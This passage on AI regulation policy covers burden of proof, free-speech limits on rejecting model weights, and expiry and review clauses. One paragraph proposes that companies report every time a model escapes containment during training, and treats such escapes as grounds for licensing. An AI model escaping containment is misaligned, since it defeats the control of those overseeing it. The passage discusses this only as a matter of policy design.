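A sensible division of the burden of proof would require the government to prove in court that a kind of model is risky enough to regulate, and the developer to supply the evidence about its own model. The developer has the training records, and a government that had to prove danger without them would usually fail. American free-speech law could conflict with this division. If weights are speech and the safety test depends on their content, the government must justify each refusal, so it couldn't reject a model merely because the developer's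 safety case was unconvincing.

Expiry dates and review clauses make it easier to act on thin evidence, because a mistaken restriction doesn't last. A review clause requires officials to re-examine a law by a certain date. An expiry date is stronger, since the law ends unless lawmakers vote to keep it. Both help a government argue that it has restricted freedom no more than necessary, and both are most useful if someone collects evidence in the meantime. In the example, the losses from five yearly delays would total 50 units, as much as the expected harm, and the delays would be largely wasted if nobody had tested the model.

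For training, lawmakers could start by setting containment conditions and requiring companies to report every time a model escapes. If models kept escaping, even harmlessly, the government would have the evidence that the Pharmacy Judgment requires before it can introduce licences, without waiting for a catastrophe.

Lawmakers may also renew a law out of habit. Congress repeatedly extended surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001 that were due to expire in 2005, and some lasted until 2020. A requirement to publish the evidence before each vote would make automatic renewal harder. A ban on publishing model weights might instead lapse by accident, and even a single day's lapse would let a developer publish a model that no later law can recall. Its review should therefore take place well before the expiry date.
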